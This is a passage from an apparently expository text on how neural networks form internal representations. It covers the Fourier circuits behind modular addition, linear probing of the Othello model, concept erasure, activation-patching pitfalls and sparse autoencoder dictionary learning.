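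With modulus 5, a single frequency puts the right answer 0.69 ahead of the next-best answer. With modulus 113, the lead at any single frequency is only about 0.0015, so the network needs several. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound under which six frequencies drawn at random have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.6 ahead of every other.

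The evidence for premise 2 comes from the weights. The embeddings contain appreciable amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those six. The matrix that turns neuron activations into output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The sines and cosines of w(a + b) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions.

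Premise 3 needs more care because a linear probe's success doesn't show that training created what it reads. The embeddings have 128 dimensions and there are only 113 numbers, so random starting vectors are almost certainly linearly independent. Some linear probe can therefore read any function of the number perfectly before training begins, including its cosine at frequency 14. Training changes how much of the embedding these functions take up. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights' spread over the frequencies became sharply more uneven between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. They also found that the network's performance with only its five final frequencies began to improve thousands of passes before its accuracy on unseen pairs did.

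For premise 4 they used ablation, which means removing part of a computation and measuring how performance changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. In a more direct test, they kept only the part of the neuron activations along the ten directions, and the loss halved. When they removed that part and kept the rest, the loss rose from less than a millionth to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give.

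Premise 1 holds here only with a qualification. The training labels are the sums, so the objective does specify a + b, and anyone who knows the sum can calculate its cosine at any frequency. But nobody specified that numbers be represented by two coordinates for each of a few frequencies. The mathematics behind this representation is old, so the structure is unspecified but familiar to people, like generation in the family trees.

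### Unnamed but hard to avoid

The main objection to the four-premise argument is that the training objective and the data may together allow only one good solution. If so, whoever chose them also fixed the structure, whether or not they knew it. In the same way, the instruction "find the number that gives 7 when you add 3" doesn't name 4 but allows no other answer.

Some of the evidence concerns the training objective. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), which reviews work on whether models represent features as directions, describes a theoretical analysis by Jiang and colleagues (2024). The analysis attributes linear structure to two standard design choices: softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy, the loss given earlier for next-token prediction. Lee and colleagues point out that the analysis applies only to the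 last layer, because it starts from the formula that converts that layer's vector into probabilities.

The formula itself shows why the data constrain the last layer so strongly. Let f(x) be the final vector for the context x, and let g(y) be the vector that the output matrix holds for the token y. The score of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), so for any two tokens

f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = log [ p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x) ]

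The right-hand side contains only probabilities. If the vectors have d dimensions, d independent equations of this kind determine f(x) uniquely. So if two models of the same width give the same probabilities in every context, and the same tokens supply the d equations in both, their final vectors differ only by one invertible linear map. Statisticians call this identifiability up to a linear map. It corresponds to the most permissive row in the previous section's table of coordinate changes, so the angle between two directions can still differ between the two models.

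Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the final vector with concepts. They assume that a set of discrete hidden concepts generates both the context and the next token. If the context and next token together reveal the concepts completely, then

f(x) = A · [log p(cᵢ | x)] + b

where the cᵢ are all the possible joint settings of the concepts, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. For a single concept with two values, such as male and female, this reduces to f(x) = a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b, where p is the probability of "male" given the context. The vector then moves along a straight line as the context makes one value more likely. A model that predicts well would thus have a direction for the concept without anyone having asked for one.

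The result assumes a perfect fit to the true probabilities, and it concerns only the last layer, for the reason Lee and colleagues give about Jiang's analysis. Twenty two-valued concepts have over a million joint settings, while a final vector has perhaps a few thousand numbers, so one generally can't recover the probabilities of the concepts from the vector. When the text reveals the concepts only approximately, the proof also requires that the tokens it relies on shift those probabilities very little. The entries of A depend on these same shifts, so it's unclear how much of the vector the concepts would then explain. The model also assumes that people would recognise the concepts, which the theorem doesn't establish.

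### Geometry from word statistics

Researchers can sometimes derive the shape of a representation from word counts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) does this for word embedding models, simple systems that learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that the main directions of variation among the learned vectors are the leading eigenvectors of a table that records, for each pair of words, how much more often they occur together than chance would predict.

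For the months, the entry depends almost entirely on how many months lie between the two words. January and February go together about as often as November and December. In a 12 × 12 table with this property, each row is the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of every such table are sines and cosines. Month m therefore has the coordinates

a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

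The first pair traces a circle, like the one Prieto and colleagues found when they compressed lists of words. The symmetry determines the sines and cosines, but the sizes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the text.

The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month-month entry from a co-occurrence table covering 25,000 words from Wikipedia, and the months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional vectors. Words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and a handful of highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. A variable that affects much of the vocabulary is therefore hard to remove from the data by deleting the obvious sentences.

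*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, the statistics of the 24 major and minor chords stay roughly the same if one shifts every chord by the same interval or applies an inversion that swaps major with minor. The theory predicts two interleaved rings of chords, and embeddings learned from the chorales match this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, the average is 0.91. But Storan and colleagues calculated the ChordBERT prediction from the model's own activations, so the match shows that the activations have the symmetric form, but not that the chord statistics produced it.

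The proofs hold for word embedding models, which learn only from pairs of words. For large language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match the observed ones. Pair counts can't fully explain the shapes in these models, because when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle in later layers than in earlier ones.

The training data also seem to affect whether a relation has a simple direction at all. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for relations whose terms rarely do, such as company and chief executive. Within each model, the architecture and objective were the same for both relations, so neither can explain the difference. Co-occurrence frequency is a plausible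 cause, although the two relations also differ in other ways, such as how often the right answer changes.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that learn the same task from the same data can work in different ways, so data and objective don't fully determine what a network learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) compares two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, attention gave every position the same fixed weight and so could only add vectors up. Both models learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but they worked differently.

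Zhong and colleagues concluded that the model with ordinary attention follows the procedure described by Nanda and colleagues, which they call the Clock. It requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The model with fixed attention averages the two points instead. With modulus 5, the midpoint between 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees, 0.81 from the centre of the circle, and the midpoint between 0 and 2 lies at 72 degrees, 0.31 from the centre. These directions are exactly opposite, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre, and so is the midpoint of every other pair whose sum is 2. The network has to find the right line, which divides the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. For this it needs absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute. The resulting score is

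|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so the correct answer gets 0.81 for 3 + 4 but 0.31 for 0 + 2, whereas the Clock gives both a score of 1. The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so a network needs several circles to compensate. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle in the fixed-attention model, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also trained models that mixed the two kinds of attention. Models with a larger share of ordinary attention learned the Clock, and wider models needed a larger share to do so.

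Many of their networks used neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones met their criterion for circular embeddings. The criterion was strict, but some of the remaining networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject the contrast between Clock and Pizza. They studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, just before the ReLU. In hundreds of trained networks, both kinds of attention produced nearly the same disc of midpoints, as did a Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out the same abstract algorithm in different ways,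 much as two programs can both perform a breadth-first search while storing their data differently.

The two sides measured different things. The disc appears at the input to the first hidden layer, while Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the output scores, which depended on a − b to different degrees in their two models. The networks may well share a first step and differ in what follows. If so, Nanda and colleagues' account of how attention helps to multiply needs revising, but their ablations still show that the answers depend on five frequencies. The periodic code also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features, combined by trigonometric identities, in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers given as pictures.

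On either reading, architecture affects what a network learns. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of summed, produces a torus (the surface of a ring) rather than a disc. McCracken and colleagues also report that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number learn all the available frequencies, half as many as the modulus. Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces this to a number that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

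The architecture, objective and task together don't explain why one network settled on frequency 14. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by the same number from 1 to 112, modulo 113, only relabels the numbers, and all correct sums remain correct. A suitable multiplier can turn frequency 14 into any of the 56 frequencies, so the full addition table gives no reason to prefer 14 to 15. The choice must come from the random starting weights or from which pairs happened to be in the training set. The training loss didn't even require a periodic solution, since the network had reached a very low loss by memorising. Without weight decay or some other pressure against complicated solutions, these networks never generalised.

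This is compatible with the identifiability result, which applies to models that give the same probabilities. Two networks can both add perfectly and still give different probabilities. The labels give the correct answer a probability of 1, which a network could match only with infinitely large scores, so every real network stops somewhere short of a perfect fit.

### Specified, determined, assigned to a unit

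"Not predefined" can mean any of three things. One is that a variable was not *specified*. A designer specifies a variable by writing down, before training, which part of the system will carry it and what its values will be. Where the four premises hold, they show that a variable was learned and not specified in this sense.

A set of conditions *determines* a structure if every successful training run under those conditions produces it, up to stated changes of coordinates. The conditions have to be listed. Training is a computer program, so conditions that include the starting weights and every detail of the procedure determine the whole network. The four premises are not about determination, so they don't support the further claim that a structure could have turned out differently.

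Training has *assigned* a variable to a unit if one neuron or coordinate represents that variable and little else. Nobody reserved neurons for particular frequencies in the network trained on addition modulo 113, but 433 of its 512 neurons each have a single frequency that explains over 85% of their variance. Training therefore assigned one frequency to most neurons, with many neurons sharing each frequency.

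| Structure | Specified? | What determines it | Assigned to a unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parent` in the rule base | Yes | The programmer's text | Yes, to one symbol |
| The sum a + b modulo 113 | Yes, at the output | The training labels | Yes, one output unit per possible sum |
| Frequency 14 in the addition network | No | Starting weights and choice of training pairs, along with everything else | No, 44 neurons share it |
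| The circle of months in word embeddings | No | Word statistics and the learning method, up to rotation | No |

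## Probing for a concept chosen in advance

The addition network was small enough for researchers to work out its method from the weights. With a large language model, they usually choose a concept in advance, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject, and test whether they can read it from the activations. They do this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the activations while the model's weights stay fixed.

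### How a linear probe is built

Building a linear probe for grammatical number takes four steps.

1. Collect several thousand openings of sentences, such as "The kids" and "The kid", and label each one y = 1 for plural or y = 0 for singular.
2. Run the model on each opening and store the activation h from one layer at the last position.
3. Fit a weight vector w and a number b so that the formula below gives probabilities close to the labels.
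4. Measure the accuracy on openings that played no part in the fitting, preferably with different nouns, since otherwise the probe may only have learned a list of words.

The formula is

p(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and fitting means minimising

loss = − Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

For a concept with more than two values, the probe has one weight vector per value and applies softmax to the scores.

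High accuracy on new openings shows that the concept is linearly available at this layer for inputs of this kind, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers it. Later parts of the model also begin with weighted sums, so they could recover it, but accuracy alone doesn't show that they do, or that training put the information there. For comparison, researchers fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network and measure the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

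### The Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player needs to know the colours on the board to tell which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares outside the centre is one token, so the model receives a game as a string of arbitrary numbers. It learns to predict the next move without being given the board, colours or rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because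 a copy trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified 20% to 23% of the squares, depending on the layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error of 1.7%. The extra flexibility barely helped on the untrained network, where the error stayed above 25%, so the flexible probe wasn't simply computing the board itself. They concluded that the model represents the board, and that the representation appears to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

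Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, depending on whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The table gives their probes' percentage accuracy at four of the eight layers, which they number from 0 to 7.

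| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | 37.0 | 35.1 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| Linear; black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Later accounts, including that of Lee and colleagues, usually quote accuracies of 62% to 75% for the linear black-and-white probes, but Li and colleagues' own error rates correspond to 77% to 80%. The two papers' figures for the untrained network are even further apart, so their test conditions evidently differed. The important comparison is within the table, where changing only the labels raises a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 99%.

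A little algebra suggests why the linear probes stalled. Let s be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when the product st is 1 and white when it is −1. Suppose the activation has one direction for s and another for t. A linear probe for black then computes ps + qt + b for some constants p, q and b. The result must be positive when (s, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and negative when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Adding the two positive cases gives 2b > 0, and adding the two negative ones gives 2b < 0, so no such probe exists. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. A linear probe can still identify empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total in Li and colleagues' data. If it identified all of them and did no better than chance on the colour of the rest, it would be right about 76% of the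 time, which is roughly the accuracy the linear probes reached.

To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations while it was running. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one square altered, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on that board. If N moves were legal, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

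Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, adding a multiple of the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. The probe's vector was trained to read the board state from the activations, so adding it to them was not guaranteed to change the model's predictions as intended. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and emptying a square reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the vector for "flipped" reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model's predictions depend on this variable as well.

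"Mine" and "yours" are more convenient variables than black and white for predicting legal moves, because the rules are the same for both players. Black and white are more obvious to someone watching a game, and Nanda and colleagues call the mistake of assuming that the model uses them too "projecting our preconceptions". In their example from physics, a neuron in a model that computes gravity encodes the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Whether a representation counts as linear thus depends partly on which variable the analyst has in mind.

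### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn to compute a concept that the activations don't encode in any convenient form, as long as they contain enough information to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this danger. For a probe that labels parts of speech, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, it has that tag wherever it occurs. The random tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only do well by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

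Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and over 20 on the random one, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may seem better at encoding parts of speech only because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

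*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language and that the best strategy for them is pure memorisation, since a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always has the same tag in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe, after a method that looked selective by other measures scored 74.48% on them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which measures how many bits it takes to encode the labels given the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of words takes more bits to describe, which raises the total.

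Researchers still use the idea behind control tasks, adapting it to whatever shortcut is available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the solution when copied into another run. States early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control. Their average lead in AUROC (where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1) was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

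### Whether probes work on new data

Held-out examples usually come from the same dataset as the training examples, so a probe can do well on them by detecting something that only correlates with the concept in that dataset. Testing the probe on other datasets is harder, and the results from 2026 are mixed.

*H-Probes* (2026) trained probes to read depth and distance in tree structures from models' activations. Probes trained on trees one or two levels deep also worked on trees three or four levels deep, and the structure also appeared in activations for school mathematics problems. The evidence was weaker for models not specially trained for reasoning.

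*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found the opposite for the proficiency of language learners, using models from the Qwen3, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The probes predicted proficiency in collections of learners' texts like those they were trained on, but not in new collections. Unlike kinship or grammatical number, proficiency may be graded differently by examiners in different places, so the labels could explain part of the failure.

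How well a probe works on new data depends partly on how far those data are from its training data and how precise the labels are. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes that estimate whether a model can answer a question transferred reasonably well between datasets in one domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to rate answers to problems from one mathematics dataset and tested them on another. On a five-point scale, their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell to about 10% to 25%. With only two grades it was 35% to 62%, similar to the score on the original dataset, but random guessing between two equally common grades would score about 50%, so even this performance was modest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*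 (2026) reports that probes in deployed systems also perform poorly on long texts and conversations of several turns.

A probe can fail to transfer for at least two reasons. The model may have no single variable for the concept across both kinds of text, or it may have one that the probe missed because its training data contained an easier cue. Accuracy alone can't show which reason applies.

### Erasing a concept

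If a model uses an encoding, removing it should change the output. For a concept with a single direction v of length 1, the simplest form of concept erasure subtracts the activation's component along v:

h′ = h − (v·h) v

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give criteria for choosing a direction, or a subspace with several dimensions, to erase. The erased part should contain all the information about the concept and nothing else, and the rest of the activation should keep all other information and reveal nothing about the concept. They measure information by how the model's own next-word probabilities relate to the concept, without training a separate probe, so their measure reflects what the model can do with the activation.

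Correlations make the first condition harder to state than it looks. In their example, one coordinate encodes whether the next verb is singular or plural, and another encodes whether it is a form of "go" or of "walk". Suppose the next word is "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time, and "go" and "walks" never occur. Erasing the number coordinate is then the right thing to do, but the other coordinate still reveals the number perfectly, because every form of "go" that occurs is singular and every form of "walk" is plural. It carries 0.88 bits of information about number, which is all the uncertainty there was. Reducing that to zero would require erasing the choice of verb as well.

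To break the correlation between number and verb, Guerner and colleagues recombine activations, pairing the concept part from one context with the remainder from another, chosen independently. By this measure, the number coordinate is the right one to erase. For grammatical number in English verbs, an existing method called LEACE found a single direction that held much of the information about number, and erasing it left most other information in place. Changing the component along one direction also controlled whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs. The same approach didn't work for grammatical gender in French. This could mean that gender isn't encoded along one direction, or that the method found the wrong one.

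### Dormant paths

The recombined activations are artificial, and a model may process them in ways it never processes ordinary ones. This is a problem for interventions generally. One common kind, activation patching, copies all or part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. To patch along a direction v of length 1, one replaces the activation h with

h + (v·h* − v·h) v

where h* is the activation from the other run.

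In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can go wrong in a network with one input x and three hidden units. The hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, meaning its value is 0 for every input. The third varies with the input and determines the output.

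In a run with x = 1, we can patch in values from a run with x = 5. Copying the third unit changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), instead adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second edit works because the difference in the disconnected first unit gives the dormant second unit a value it never has in normal operation. Its effect on the output is the same as if the diagonal normally carried x there.

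Makelov and colleagues found signs of the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence about Mary and John that ends with John giving something "to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had identified the components that carry the relevant information, whether the repeated name came first or second, and the MLP in layer 8 was not among them. Yet patching a direction that an automated search found in that MLP removed 46.7% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. The figure fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its figure falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A figure above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average after patching.

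Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good directions. The check reduces the third unit of the toy network to the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Their calculation doesn't rescale the vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires. If we rescale it, the output reaches 5, but the misleading diagonal then passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal does better than the good direction, with an output of 2.6. The check is therefore useless in the toy network, where only one direction affects the output. GPT-2's MLP has several hundred such directions, so the check can be more informative there.

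Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the suspect direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with the roughly 85% they regularly see in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the right name's lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Their test of replacing the MLP's whole activation seems more telling, because the right name's lead grew by 8%. If the direction normally carried the signal, replacing the whole activation should have transferred it too, unless something else in the same layer cancels it. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely, since their results suggest it would have to occur in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

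Wu and colleagues prefer to call these cases discoveries about distributed representations rather than illusions. The distinction matters when testing whether a model uses a representation on ordinary inputs, because an edit can succeed through a path that those inputs never activate. It may not matter to someone who wants to control a model.

### Redundant paths

The opposite error is also possible. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature the model uses can look unnecessary, because if the model computes something in two ways, removing one may leave the output unchanged. Some components even stay inactive until an intervention disables another component, and then take over its function.

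The Othello model probably has more than one way of finding legal moves, at least one of which uses its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the model's predictions changed reliably. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model could be using a simpler rule late in a game, when most empty squares may be legal moves. Yet edits to the board representation still worked in this phase, leaving 0.11 errors against 1.99.

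### The choice of labels

Controls and interventions can correct a wrong conclusion about a labelled concept, but they can't supply a missing label. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. A probe's failure is equally specific to those choices. The linear probes for black and white failed on a model that encoded the ownership of every disc almost perfectly, and more training data for those probes would not have revealed it. Nanda and colleagues found the better labels because "mine" and "yours" are ordinary ideas that a person could think to try. If a model encodes a variable that nobody has thought of, researchers won't have the labels they need to train a probe for it.

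## Dictionary learning: extracting features without labels

Unlike probing, dictionary learning needs only activations, not labels. It looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, that can approximately reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few of them. People then work out what each direction responds to, so nobody has to think of concepts like "mine" and "yours" beforehand.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) traces dictionary learning to a 1996 paper on sparse coding by Olshausen and Field, which modelled biological neurons as the sparse factors underlying natural images. Researchers studying language models instead look for sparse factors underlying the models' activations.

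Sparse coding has to find a set of directions and how much of each direction is in every data point. When the set is overcomplete, a classic method searches for a sparse combination for each data point separately. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with a small network that computes all the amounts in one pass.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classic methods and chose the SAE because it can handle billions of activations and is only about as powerful as an MLP layer. A stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot read. Garg and colleagues later proved a gap between linear readings and unrestricted decoding, which makes this a real risk.

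### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation h, the encoder computes a value for each latent i:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + aᵢ)

The decoder then reconstructs the activation from these values:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The vector eᵢ and the number aᵢ determine when latent i is active, and dᵢ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these, along with the vector b, to minimise

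loss = average over activations of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activity of the latents. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. Without it, the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every zᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton and colleagues used this version, while Bricken and colleagues fixed every length at 1.

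The loss has no term for concept names or the language model's output. Many papers call the latents "features", but the loss doesn't guarantee that the language model uses them.

### How the penalty chooses a unit

Suppose the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. Each row of the table reconstructs the activation (3, 4) exactly.

| z₁, z₂, z₃ | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
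|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | 7 | 25 |
| 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 25 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, so it can't be used to choose between them. The absolute-value penalty is lowest in the row that uses only d₃. A penalty on squares would be lowest in the middle row, where all three latents are active, so it wouldn't produce a sparse description.

The model might compute with the two coordinates separately, in which case the dictionary has merged two features into one latent. Or it might use the combination as a single feature, in which case d₃ is the right description. The activation is (3, 4) either way, so the selection of d₃ depends on the penalty as well as the data.

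The penalty also makes the values of active latents too small. If only d₃ is active, with value z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent's value is 4.5 and the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6). Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms SAEs.

The encoder has to arrive at (0, 0, 5) in one pass, although (3, 4) has a positive dot product with all three directions. If it simply used the decoder's directions, it would return 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the data consist of the activations (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4). The following encoder (with rounded weights) gives the sparsest answer for each:

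| Latent | eᵢ | aᵢ | Value for (3, 0) | Value for (0, 4) | Value for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1.33, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (1.67, 1.25) | −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The encoder's vectors differ from the decoder's directions. Bricken and colleagues found something similar in trained SAEs, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder vectors that pointed further apart, which helps to distinguish the latents. But the encoder only approximates a full search. For the activation (6, 8), this encoder gives latent 3 a value of 15, when the correct value is 10. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat encoding error as a separate problem from a poor dictionary or a lack of data.

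### Training a dictionary and reading it

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They proceeded in four steps.

1. *Collect activations.* They ran the model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and stored the MLP activations for 250 tokens from each, a total of 10 billion vectors.
2. *Fit the dictionary.* They trained each SAE on about 8 billion of these vectors. Four times during training, they looked for latents that had stopped responding and restarted them on activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.
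3. *Read the inputs that activate a latent.* One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded mainly to text in Arabic script.
4. *Intervene on the latent.* They changed its value while the model was running and compared the outputs.

The third step is more reliable if it covers weak responses as well as strong ones. Arabic script accounted for 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those that activated the latent. It made up 98% of the tokens that activated the latent most strongly and 25% of those that activated it most weakly, so the strongest examples alone would have made the latent look more selective than it was. The latent also did not respond to some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activated a different latent.

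In the fourth step, changing the latents' values from zᵢ to z′ᵢ means replacing the activation h with

h′ = h + Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

As Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, this edit keeps the part of h that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Giving the model an edited reconstruction instead would remove that part too, so it would be unclear which change caused the effect.

When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. They also held latents at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched their interpretations of those latents. Since the SAE had no access to the model's output, these results are independent evidence that the latents play a part in the model's computation. Examining individual neurons would not have revealed the Arabic latent, because the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture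 of non-English languages.

To see how typical such latents were, one of the paper's authors rated samples of neurons and latents on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activity. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about them. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater and 162 units, and the comparison left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were never or almost never active.

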